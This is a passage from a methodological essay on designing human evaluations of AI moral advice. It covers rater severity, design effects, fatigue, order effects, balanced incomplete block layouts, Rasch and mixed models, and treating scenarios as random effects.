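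Giving the same ten people more responses would hardly help, because the standard error can't fall below √(0.5/10), or 0.22 points. Ten people are also too few to give a good estimate of how much severity varies, and allowing for that widens the 95% margin of error from about 0.45 to 0.52 points.

The overall mean matters to a researcher who wants to claim that AI advice scores above 5 on average, or to compare its scores with those from another study. When the same people rate two systems only to find out which is better, each rater's severity cancels out, but a rater's preference for one system's style still biases the comparison.

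Suppose raters' preferences for one system over the other vary with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, which is a variance of 0.2. A preference raises one system's scores by half its size and lowers the other's by half, so it accounts for a quarter of 0.2, or 0.05, of the remainder variance of 1.1. That leaves 1.05 for everything else. If each rater judges both responses to a scenario, then:

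variance of the average difference = 0.2 / number of raters + 2 × 1.05 / 200

The standard error of the difference is 0.17 points with ten raters and 0.12 with 40. Treating all the ratings as independent would give 0.10 for both panels.

| Responses per rater | Raters | Design effect for the overall mean | Standard error of the overall mean | Standard error of the difference between systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
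| 40 (20 pairs) | 10 | 13.2 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 10 (5 pairs) | 40 | 3.8 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 (1 pair) | 200 | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

For comparing systems, most of the improvement comes from increasing the panel from ten people to 40. Having each person judge only one response makes the comparison slightly worse, because nobody rates both systems.

### Simulations that track raters across items

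The simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treated ratings of different items as independent. The same four researchers dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (May 2026). They again looked for the smallest budget needed to distinguish a model that rates as people do from a noisier one. This time they resampled real ratings in three ways instead of drawing from fitted distributions.

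The first scheme suits data in which every rater rated every item, such as DICES-350. It draws items at random, then raters, and uses each rater's scores on all the chosen items, so a harsh rater is harsh on all of them. The second scheme draws raters separately for each item from the people who rated it, so it doesn't preserve the correlation between one person's ratings of different items. The third is for data like the Stanford Toxicity dataset, in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. It draws batches first, then comments and raters within each batch.

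For accuracy on the toxicity data, the budget rose from 500 ratings under the second scheme to 2,500 under the third. In the table, "not tracked" means the second scheme, and "tracked" means the first scheme for DICES-350 and the third for toxicity.

| Dataset and metric | 30% noise, not tracked | 30% noise, tracked | 20% noise, not tracked | 20% noise, tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
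| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, Wins | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES-350, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | More than 50,000 |
| DICES-350, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| DICES-350, Wins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 ratings. The threshold for accuracy on the toxicity data could be between 250 and 500 ratings without tracking and between 1,000 and 2,500 with it, so the increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Where the DICES-350 budgets did not change, the p-values were still higher with tracking. For accuracy at 30% noise, the p-value was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it.

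Tracking raters also raised the best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error at 30% noise, from 40 to 100 on DICES-350 and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. For accuracy on the toxicity data, the best number stayed at one.

The data limit these results considerably. The method needs datasets that identify each rater across items, which public datasets often don't do. Only DICES-350 and the toxicity data allowed a comparison with and without tracking raters. The toxicity dataset has only five ratings per comment, so a simulation with 20 ratings per comment reuses those five people's scores without adding the opinions of 15 more people. When the researchers cut DICES-350 to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity, which suggests that some of the difference between the datasets comes from the number of raters rather than the subject.

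The researchers also say that their schemes may need changes for panels that overlap only partly, as in most studies of moral advice. The exact budgets therefore don't apply to such studies, but the direction of the error is the same, because it follows from the same arithmetic as the design effect.

### Fatigue

One person's ratings would be correlated even without fatigue, which is a separate problem. Kern, Eckman and colleagues suspected in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) that boredom and fatigue had lowered the quality of labels in the second half of a task. Beck, Eckman and colleagues looked for such a change in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), using the same dataset, in which 908 American Prolific users had each judged 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language.

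In a study by Beck and colleagues, raters were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the last tweet in a batch "hate speech" than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it "offensive". The tweets were in random order, so the later ones should have been no milder on average. The researchers suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, but say their data can't establish it.

The evidence for the decline is also weaker than the published standard errors imply. Fifteen people judged each tweet, and all of them saw it in the same position, but the standard errors match a calculation that treats all 44,550 judgments as independent. If two people's labels for the same tweet have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.3, or 5.2, and the standard errors should be about 2.3 times as large. The decline for offensive language would still be statistically significant,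 but the one for hate speech would not.

The layout of the questions affected labels more than a tweet's position did. At the start of a batch, people labelled about 28% of tweets as hate speech when both questions were on one screen, and 35% when they had already judged all 50 tweets for offensiveness. A rater's load therefore includes the number and arrangement of questions. Each rater in Aharoni and colleagues' study read only ten pairs of passages but answered ten questions about each pair, and earlier answers may have affected later ones.

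Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied a much heavier load. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches of 500. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. (The coefficient is Randolph's kappa, a version of S for more than two raters.)

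Fatigue may explain this, and Abdulmumin and colleagues found some support for that. The students' runs of identical labels grew from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 tweets during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the students were labelling automatically. But randomly ordered labels in the final dataset's proportions (about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) would form runs averaging 1.6 tweets. A student who began to use "neutral" more often would produce somewhat longer runs even while reading carefully.

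Scheduling is another possible explanation for the decline in agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, kappa was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. The students worked at nearly the same time in the early batches and increasingly far apart later, as tests and deadlines filled their calendars. A kappa of 0.98 is very high for a task with an unclear boundary between negative and neutral. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students working side by side may have talked. If they did, the early agreement was too high and the later figures are more realistic.

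None of this gives a maximum load for moral advice, which takes longer to read than a tweet. The public raters in Terwiesch and Meincke's study took about two minutes per text, so 40 texts would take about 80 minutes at that pace. If a tired rater gives every text the same score for the last quarter of a session, the measured difference between two systems shrinks by a quarter. Random order keeps fatigue from favoring either system, but the measured difference still shrinks.

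### Effects of what the rater has just read

Ratings can also depend on the previous item. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analysed scores for machine translations. Online workers had scored how well each translated sentence kept the meaning of the original, on a scale from 0 to 100. At least 15 acceptable workers had scored each set of 100 sentences.

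A translation scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a good translation than when it followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they all saw the sentences in the same order. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the hypothetical study, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations would be about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale.

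In two yes-or-no tasks, the effect was reversed, and careful workers tended not to give the same answer twice in a row. They may have expected the answers to alternate more often than they really did. Mathur and colleagues found no clear effect among good workers who scored the emotions in news headlines.

Their remedy is to give each worker a separate random order. Each worker's scores still depend on the items they saw earlier, but these effects differ between workers and average out. Even with a fixed order, a system's average over many sentences is fairly safe from these effects if the systems are mixed at random, but the scores of individual responses are not.

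The order in which people judge cases affects moral judgment too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size among philosophers and two comparison groups. In "Switch", one of their best-known trolley problems, a person saves five people by diverting a runaway vehicle onto a track where it kills one. In "Push", the person saves the five by pushing someone into the vehicle's path. People who judged Push first were more likely to rate the two acts as morally equivalent.

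Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated two trolley problems from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Participants also chose between a safe and a risky rescue programme, and the researchers described both options in terms of either lives saved or deaths.

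Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The philosophers' judgments depended on order and wording as much as the other academics' did. The delay made no difference, and neither did familiarity with the problems, a previously stable opinion or expertise on the issues. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), later research has confirmed these findings.

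A rater who condemns Push and then changes a later score to be consistent with that judgment may have noticed a real similarity between the two cases. But a study's result shouldn't depend on which dilemma came first. Recruiting ethicists doesn't prevent this order effect, so giving each rater a separate random order is as useful for experts as for the public.

### Wrongs that seem less wrong the second time

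A rater who judges several systems' advice on the same dilemma may read about the same wrongdoing several times. Effron (2022), in *The Moral Repetition Effect*, ran seven experiments with 3,301 people and found that they judged a wrong less harshly if they had already read about it. Repetition seems to dull the emotional reaction. The effect disappeared when Effron told people to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion.

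Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether the effect lasts outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted 607 people in the United States headlines, eight of which described fictitious wrongs by companies, such as a cosmetics firm harming animals. Participants saw some of these headlines more often than others. On day 16 they rated how unethical the eight familiar wrongs and eight new ones were, from 0 to 100.

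The familiar wrongs scored 1.43 points lower than the new ones, 79.4 against 80.9. The standardised effect (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of individual differences) was 0.12, compared with 0.25, or about 3 points, in earlier laboratory experiments with similar headlines. Each further repetition had less effect than the one before. In the fitted model, scores drop by about 0.55 points each time the number of views doubles, or 2.2 points between the first view and the sixteenth.

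Two further experiments in Brady and Effron's supplement found reductions of 1.87 points among 1,003 people and 3.09 points among 807. But repetition can also suggest that many people are outraged. In the main article, *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) added a note to each repeated headline that it had drawn more than a million negative reactions. With this note, repetition no longer made people more lenient.

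The effect is real but small. A shift of 3 points out of 100 equals less than 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants in these experiments also rated how bad an act was, rather than the quality of advice about it, which is what raters judge in a study of AI advice. A rater whose anger at a cheating husband has faded might score lenient advice higher, but these experiments didn't test that.

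If system A's response always comes first, raters will be less angry when they judge system B's. Randomizing the order for each rater and scenario prevents this. Another option is to show both responses under a single copy of the dilemma, so that raters read about the wrongdoing only once.

The experiments compared repeated wrongs with new ones in the same session. General numbing would have lowered the scores for both, so the experiments don't show whether reading about 40 different wrongs makes people more lenient. The decline that Beck and colleagues found over 50 different tweets is more direct evidence of such numbing, but fatigue could explain it equally well.

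### What timing checks catch and miss

Researchers often try to remove careless answers by setting a minimum time. The 20-second minimum in the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues removed far more answers from the students than from the other two panels.

| Panel | Payment | Excluded | Kept | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | None | 46 | 263 | 14.9% |
| Prolific users | $15 | 16 | 517 | 3.0% |
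| Experts | $250 gift card | 0 | 110 | 0% |

The check catches people who hardly read anything. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read about 80 words in 20 seconds. The Prolific users took around three minutes per comparison, so someone who spent 30 seconds on each would have passed the check with a sixth of the usual reading time. Someone who left the page open without reading it and then picked an answer at random would also have passed.

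The students' 15% therefore suggests that some of their remaining answers may have been careless too, since a careless answer can take longer than 20 seconds. Random answers pull a comparison toward 50%, and the students chose GPT-4's advice only 51.3% of the time. However, if a fifth of their remaining choices had been random and the rest had matched the Prolific users' 59.6%, they would have chosen GPT-4's advice 57.7% of the time. Careless answers alone probably don't explain why the students were less keen on the AI's advice.

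The table doesn't establish that payment makes people careful, because the panels also differed in profession, recruitment and load. The experts' perfect record shows only that they took their time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's philosophers also took their time, some because the survey forced them to, but the order of the dilemmas still influenced them.

Raters can also speed up without agreeing less. In the study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to less than nine by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement stayed high. The sharpest fall in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came after the student raters' speed had levelled off. They labelled the tweets they agreed on about as quickly as the ones they disagreed on, so a stricter time limit would not have picked out the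 disputed labels.

Test items give more direct evidence of attention. The translation sets that Mathur and colleagues analysed included ten deliberately damaged translations and the undamaged versions, and workers who didn't score the damaged ones lower failed the check. Some translations also appeared twice to test consistency. The rejected workers' scores depended about six times as strongly on the previous score as the good workers' did (a coefficient of 0.192 against 0.030).

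An equivalent for moral advice would be a response that answers a different letter, which an attentive reader should notice regardless of their moral views. Two such responses would make up 20% of a load of 10 and 5% of a load of 40.

### Reasons for a heavier load

Practice can make raters better. Among the good workers in Mathur and colleagues' study, the previous score influenced the next one most in the first third of the 100 sentences (coefficient 0.044), less in the second third (0.032) and least in the last (0.015). The researchers think people need time to settle on how to use the scale. The rejected workers did not improve in this way. Someone who rates only ten responses may never get past this early stage, although a few practice responses that don't count toward the results might help.

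Training is another reason. The clinicians in Yu and colleagues' study of medical chatbots had 90 minutes of it before scoring 252 answers each, and it would make little sense to train a person that long for ten answers. The best load depends on the cost of adding a rater, c_p, compared with the cost of having someone rate another pair of responses, c_q. For a fixed budget, the standard error of the difference between the systems is smallest when the number of pairs per rater is:

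m* = √((c_p / c_q) × (1 − ρ) / ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's preferences on different scenarios. In the hypothetical study it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 2 × 1.05), or 0.087. At two minutes per response, a pair takes four minutes. If recruiting and instructing a member of the public costs as much as ten minutes of rating, the best load is √(2.5 × 10.5), or about five pairs. With 90 minutes of paid training, it is about 15 pairs. The formula leaves out fatigue, which would reduce the best load, and improvement with practice, which would increase it.

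Researchers can also estimate a rater's severity more precisely when that rater judges more responses. In the hypothetical study, severity has a standard deviation of 0.71 points across raters. Even if the true quality of the response is known, a single rating measures a person's severity with a standard error of 1.05 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Ten ratings reduce the standard error to 0.33 points, and 40 reduce it to 0.17. With ten or more ratings per person, a researcher can usually identify the harshest raters and adjust for them.

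A rater's preference for one system is harder to measure than their severity. In this example, preferences have a standard deviation of 0.45 points across raters, and the standard error for one rater's preference is 0.65 points with five pairs and 0.32 with 20. A researcher who wants to know which raters favour which system therefore needs each rater to judge close to the full set of 40 responses. If the researcher only wants to estimate how much preferences vary across the panel, it is enough for many raters to judge a few pairs each.

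For a panel from the general public, these figures support using about 40 people, each judging five pairs. This takes each person about 20 minutes and makes the comparison almost as precise as having 200 people judge one pair each.

Experts are harder to find, so each may have to read more. If six experts judge five pairs each, the standard error of the difference between the systems is 0.32 points. If each judges all 20 pairs, it falls to 0.23, but that would take more than two hours at the pace of Terwiesch and Meincke's experts. The standard error would stay at or above 0.18 however many more pairs the same six people judged.

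## Balance: which rater judges which scenario and system

In the hypothetical study, 40 people who judge ten responses each supply the 400 ratings, but the researcher still has to decide who judges which responses. Suppose a cheaper version has ten raters and 200 ratings. Five raters judge all 20 of system A's responses, and the other five judge all 20 of system B's. Severity has a variance of 0.5 across raters, so the average severity of five people has a variance of 0.5/5, and the difference between the two groups has twice that:

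standard error from severity = √(0.5/5 + 0.5/5) = 0.45 points

Even if the systems are equally good, one will look at least 0.45 points better in about a third of such studies because its raters happened to be more lenient. Adding scenarios doesn't reduce this error, because each system would still have the same five raters. Having all ten raters judge ten responses from each system removes the error without changing the number of ratings, because a harsh rater then lowers both averages equally.

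### Assignment designs

The alternatives to a crossed design share out the responses in different ways. In a nested design, each rater judges only one system or only one group of scenarios. In a random-subset design, each rater gets a random selection. In a balanced incomplete block design, every rater judges the same number of scenarios, every scenario has the same number of raters, and every pair of scenarios has the same number of raters in common. (A "block" is the set of scenarios that one rater judges.)

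The table shows the error that rater severity alone adds to two kinds of comparison, before any statistical adjustment. Every design uses 400 ratings. The comparison between scenarios averages the scores of both systems.

| Design | What each rater judges | Error in comparing systems | Error in comparing two scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed, 10 raters | All 40 responses | 0 | 0 |
| Nested in systems, 20 raters | One system's 20 responses | 0.32 | 0 |
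| Random responses, 40 raters | Ten responses drawn from all 40 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Random scenarios, 40 raters | Both responses to five random scenarios | 0 | 0.28 |
| Nested in scenarios, 40 raters in four groups | Both responses to the group's five scenarios | 0 | 0 within a group, 0.32 between groups |
| Balanced incomplete blocks, about 40 raters | Both responses to five planned scenarios | 0 | 0.28 |

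Any design in which each rater judges both responses to a scenario keeps the comparison between systems fair. In the last column, planned blocks have the same average error as random assignment, but they spread it evenly across scenarios. If 40 raters each draw five of 20 scenarios at random, a scenario gets ten raters on average, but the one drawn least often will typically get about five and the one drawn most often about 15.

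Researchers have used several of these designs to study moral judgment. Aharoni and colleagues used a crossed design. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, each person saw five random dilemmas out of 20. The 212 people who chose between two pieces of advice without knowing who wrote them therefore made about 53 choices per dilemma. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a nested design, in which six groups of people each judged a separate set of 50 scenarios.

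Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe another option, the counterbalanced design. Each rater judges every scenario but sees only one system's response to it, and other raters see the other system's. This cancels out a rater's general severity but not their reaction to a particular scenario. Someone who hates secrets between spouses might mark down any advice about the hidden trust fund, which would lower the score of whichever system's advice they see. The design is useful when seeing both versions would reveal the purpose of the study. The survey in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) had 132 participants and four versions of each of 20 scenarios, and each person saw only one version of a scenario.

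In the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, each rater who scored single pieces of advice most likely saw advice from only one author. The article states that the author was "chosen at random", which could mean once per dilemma or once per rater. If it was once per dilemma, about 800 scores with a standard deviation of 1.6 would give the difference between GPT-4 and Appiah a standard error of at most 0.11 points, but the published confidence interval implies 0.19. The degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate, are about 81, which is close to the number of raters.

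The published interval for the whole sample already allows for this, but the problem is larger for the six experts. If three of them scored Appiah and three scored GPT-4, differences in rater severity alone would give the gap between the two averages a standard error of about 0.58 points, using the variance assumed here. The nearly identical averages from the experts would then be even weaker evidence of a tie.

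### Riley and colleagues' experiments on assignment

Because three translators had rated every system's version of each document, Riley and colleagues could simulate studies that assigned the same work in different ways. They tried three ways of grouping the work. In one, a single rater judged all the systems' translations of a document. In another, each rater judged the same number of translations from every system, but of different documents. The third had no restrictions.

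They measured how well the results held up with stable ranking probability:

SRP = ordered pairs of studies in which the second confirms the first / all ordered pairs of studies

As before, the second study confirms the first only if it reverses none of the first study's significant differences. The second study's own differences don't have to be significant. Riley and colleagues chose a strict measure because most of their systems were easy to tell apart, and a measure with partial credit would hardly have varied. A weakness is that a study with no significant differences counts as confirmed by any other study. They also acknowledge that a ranking can be stable and wrong. But they tried about a dozen measures, and the same designs did best on all of them.

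Compared with unrestricted assignment, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled stability for German and greatly improved it for Chinese. Balancing the systems across different documents achieved much of this improvement, but generally not all of it. This fits the fact that both methods cancel differences in rater severity, but only the first cancels raters' reactions to particular documents.

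For workload, they used normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ (p × log p) / log(number of raters)

Here p is one rater's share of the ratings. Entropy is 1 when everyone does the same amount and 0 when one person does everything, but it can be near 1 even when the work is considerably unequal. Suppose that in the hypothetical study ten raters judge 14 pairs each and the other 30 judge two each. Entropy is 0.88, but raters' preferences for one system's style add as much error as they would in a panel of 19 raters with equal loads. Such uneven loads can easily occur on a platform that lets people take as many tasks as they like.

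Equal workloads made the rankings more stable for German and less stable for Chinese. Riley and colleagues attribute this to an unusual pattern in the data, in which the Chinese translators disagreed more about individual documents but agreed more about the systems overall. When one translator rated nearly all of a large set of documents, the disagreements averaged out and the ranking was much the same whoever that translator was. When three translators shared the set, each rated fewer documents and the rankings varied more. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, along with training and clear guidelines to reduce disagreement about individual documents.

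The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the simulation may have contributed to the result. The Chinese documents were split into two halves, each rated by three translators. At the most unequal workload, a single translator rated each half, so only nine different studies were possible from a given set of documents. About one in nine pairs of simulated studies would have contained nearly identical ratings and agreed automatically. The Chinese result is therefore a poor reason to let a few people do most of the rating.

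Riley and colleagues also tried to correct for severity by converting scores to z-scores:

z = (score − rater's average) / rater's standard deviation

Using z-scores helped most when the study design was poor. For Chinese, it could make up for a lack of grouping. It also made German studies with very unequal workloads more stable, though not as stable as balanced ones. The improvement was often small in well-designed studies, so the paper recommends z-scores only weakly.

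Z-scores can also hide a real difference between systems. If five people judge only system A and five others judge only system B, each person's z-scores average zero, so both systems average zero even if one is far better.

Riley and colleagues' raters saw one translation at a time. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested showing raters several at once. Professional translators marked errors in Japanese translations and scored each one from 0 to 100, with one to four translations on screen. With three, they took 53.7 seconds per passage instead of 77.8, and the average gap between two people's scores fell from 20.0 to 17.0 points. They did not become more consistent with their own earlier scores.

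All ten systems also scored higher with three translations on the screen than with one. The weakest rose most, from 58.0 to 64.5, while the top scorer rose from 80.4 to 83.2, and the ranking hardly changed. Scores for moral advice might shift in a similar way, so averages from studies that show one response at a time may not be comparable with those from studies that show two.

### A layout for 40 raters

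If each of 40 raters judges both systems' responses to five of the 20 scenarios, each scenario has ten raters.

A balanced incomplete block design, in which every pair of scenarios has the same number of raters in common, is impossible with these numbers. The ten raters of a given scenario each judge four others, which makes 40 judgements to divide among the 19 other scenarios, and 40/19 isn't a whole number. The researcher can get very close by numbering the scenarios from 1 to 20 around a circle. Rater 1 judges scenarios 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13, and each of the next 19 raters judges the previous rater's set shifted one place round the circle. Rater 21 judges 1, 11, 13, 17 and 18, and the sets for the last 19 raters shift in the same way. Every pair of scenarios then has two raters in common, except pairs four places apart, which have three.

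| Rater | Scenarios with A's response first | Scenarios with B's response first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 8, 13 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | 9, 14 |
| … | … | … |
| 20 | 20, 1, 3 | 7, 12 |
| 21 | 17, 18 | 1, 11, 13 |
| 22 | 18, 19 | 2, 12, 14 |
| … | … | … |
| 40 | 16, 17 | 20, 10, 12 |

Each scenario has five raters who see A's response first and five who see B's first, so any effect of position on the scores is the same for both systems. The researcher should assign people to the rows at random and shuffle the five scenarios separately for each person. If somebody drops out, a replacement can take the same row.

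With 21 scenarios and 42 raters, the balance can be exact, with every pair of scenarios sharing exactly two raters. The first rater judges scenarios 1, 2, 5, 15 and 17. Each subsequent rater's scenario numbers are one higher than the previous rater's, with 1 following 21. Raters 22 to 42 repeat the assignments of the first 21.

The researcher could more simply divide the 40 raters into four separate groups with five scenarios each. The comparison between systems would be just as precise, because each rater would still judge both systems. The overlap helps with other questions, such as which dilemmas both systems handle badly. With separate groups, a low score could mean a difficult dilemma or a harsh group, and the standard error of the difference between two scenarios from different groups is about 0.46 points. With overlapping groups, the researcher can estimate raters' severity and adjust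 for it, which reduces the standard error to about 0.36.

Overlap between raters can be quite uneven. For German, Riley and colleagues rotated seven raters through seven groups of documents, so that A, B and C judged one group, B, C and D the next, and so on. A and B shared two groups, while A and D shared none. If the trios had been ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC, every pair would have shared exactly one group, with the same amount of work for each rater.

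### Adjusting for severity afterwards

If the assignment was uneven, a statistical model can sometimes correct for it. In education, examiners often use the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. Without its term for the difficulty of test questions, the equation in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) becomes:

log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = quality − severity − threshold for k

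The threshold allows some steps on the scale to be harder than others, so moving from 6 to 7 can require a larger improvement than moving from 4 to 5. Suppose a response has a quality of 1.0 and the threshold for a 5 is 0.2. If a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 is deciding between a 4 and a 5, the log-odds of a 5 are 1.3, a probability of 79%. For a harsh rater with a severity of 0.5, the probability is 57%. The software estimates each response's quality and each rater's severity from all the scores.

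According to *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020), the model requires each rater to be consistent, so that a single severity figure summarises how that person uses the scale. Raters don't have to agree with each other, and a harsh rater should give the same comment a different score than a lenient one.

A linear mixed model can also estimate severity. It treats the points on the scale as equally spaced, which is a simplification, but makes it easy to let raters differ in their preferences between systems:

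score = average + system + rater + scenario + rater's preference for the system + system's advantage in the scenario + remainder

The model includes raters and scenarios as "random effects", which means it treats those in the study as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies.

Neither model can separate system quality from rater severity in the study where five people judge only system A and five others judge only system B. If system A's true quality were one point higher and its raters one point harsher, the expected scores would be the same. According to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, part of the manual for the Rasch program Facets, data that split into unconnected groups have infinitely many solutions, all equally likely. The researcher can get an answer by assuming that the two groups of raters are equally severe on average. This is reasonable if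 raters were assigned at random, but the standard error of 0.45 points remains.

Connecting the groups takes few ratings. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes 12 judges and 32 students who each wrote three essays. A crossed design, in which every judge read every essay, required 1,152 ratings. In the smallest plan, one judge read each essay, and each student's three essays went to three different judges. Those 96 ratings, 8% as many, were enough to put all the judges on the same scale, although with low precision.

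Another method is to have all raters score a few common items. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, a study of a spoken English test, all the raters scored six benchmark tapes as well as their own share. Smaller sets of these tapes were also enough to connect the raters. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, also recommend a common set for all raters when most work gets only one rating.

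But a connected design can still be imprecise. Suppose the two groups of five also rate six common responses, which adds 60 ratings. The difference between the groups' average severity then has a standard error of √(2 × 1.1 / 30), or about 0.27 points. That is better than 0.45, but having everyone judge both systems would have removed the error without any extra ratings.

The adjustment is also unreliable if severity isn't a fixed trait. Raters can become harsher or more lenient during a study, or be harsh about some things and generous about others. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted Rasch models to nine language models' ratings of hate speech and found that the language models differed from human raters in severity, in how they used the scale, and in how they responded to the identity of the group under attack. One severity figure per rater can't correct for all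 these differences. Similarly, a Rasch model for moral advice wouldn't account for a rater's preference for one system's style unless the researcher added a term for it.

Small loads are another limitation. Winsteps recommends 30 observations for each rater and response, and ten for each point on the scale. In the 40-rater layout, each rater gives ten ratings and each response receives ten, so estimates for individuals would be rough. Mixed models have a similar problem with very few raters, and the software may fail to find a solution if there are many random effects. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including all the random effects a design can support, but accept leaving out some complicated interactions if the software fails. They also warn that standard methods for missing data assume the data are missing at random, which would be false if, for example, raters skipped the dilemmas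 they found most upsetting.

### Scenarios as a sample

Judd and colleagues' models treat both scenarios and raters as samples. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark criticised language researchers for generalising to all words from experiments that tested only a few, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Wolsiefer explains that if an analysis ignores variation between items, its results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same items.

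Suppose the hypothetical study's two systems are equally good on average across all moral questions, but each is better on some. In a random set of 20 scenarios, one system will usually have a small advantage by chance, typically about 0.12 points with the variances assumed earlier. A large panel measures it precisely, and researchers who ignore the variation between scenarios in their analysis will mistake the advantage for a real overall difference.

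The table shows the effect of increasing the panel size. The number of scenarios stays at 20, each rater judges five pairs, and raters' preferences and other noise are the same as in the previous section. The third column assumes a correct analysis and a true difference of 0.3 points. The last column assumes no true difference.

| Raters | Standard error | Chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference | False positives if the analysis ignores scenarios |
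|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 38% | 16% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 60% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 64% | 84% |

The false-positive rate should be 5%, but it rises towards 100% as the researcher adds raters. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) describes the same effect. A correct analysis keeps the rate at 5%, but its chance of finding the real difference never exceeds about 64%, however many raters take part. With 400 raters and 40 scenarios, that chance would be about 87%.

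Judd and colleagues say this ceiling surprises many psychologists, who expect enough participants to guarantee adequate power. In one field they cite, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets (the things participants judge). Their example is a medium-sized difference between two separate sets of targets. If variation between targets makes up 30% of all the variation in scores, their formula implies a maximum power of about 20% with eight targets and 70% with 32. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) reports a case based on real data, in which 45 online participants were enough for 80% power with 90 items, but even 96 participants gave less than 60% with 20 items.

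Maximum power is higher in studies of moral advice where both advisers answer the same dilemmas, but it is still low with only ten scenarios. With the same variances, even an unlimited panel would detect a true difference of 0.3 points only about 34% of the time. If Aharoni and colleagues' 286 raters had given scores like those in the hypothetical study, an analysis that ignored scenarios would have had a false-positive rate of about 68%. GPT-4's lead on nearly all the quality questions doesn't remove this concern, because all the questions were about the same ten acts.

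With 20 dilemmas, the pilot study by Meincke and colleagues is better placed to generalize to new dilemmas. Its model for the scores allows for differences in how highly people rated the advice on each dilemma, but assumes that GPT-4's advantage over Appiah was the same for all of them. Its interval therefore describes how new raters might judge the advice on these 20 dilemmas. If the advantage varied as much as in the hypothetical study, the margin of error for new dilemmas would be about ±0.45 points instead of ±0.37. The model for the comparisons lets the preference for GPT-4 vary between dilemmas. In that model, the overall preference of 57% is still significant, but only just, with an interval equivalent to roughly 50% to 64%.

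Treating scenarios as a random effect accounts for the fact that the researcher could have chosen other dilemmas. One objection is that researchers rarely choose scenarios at random, but nobody recruits raters at random from all of humanity either. The result applies to dilemmas like those in the study. Twenty columns from one American newspaper are a reasonable sample of the problems its readers send in, but they provide little evidence about dilemmas in, for example, a village in Laos.

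Sometimes the researcher cares only about a fixed set of scenarios. A company that wants to know which system did better on its own 20 test cases can ignore the sampling of scenarios, as long as it makes no claims about other cases.

### When a few dilemmas produce the result

Terwiesch and Meincke report that the MBA students' low scores for usefulness came mainly from a few dilemmas. The students' averages were 4.27 for Appiah and 4.21 for GPT-4, although the median for both was 5. This didn't affect the comparison much, since both advisers scored low. But each student judged only about six random texts, so the low scores could partly reflect which students were assigned those dilemmas. A mixed model could help separate the effect of the dilemmas from that of the students.

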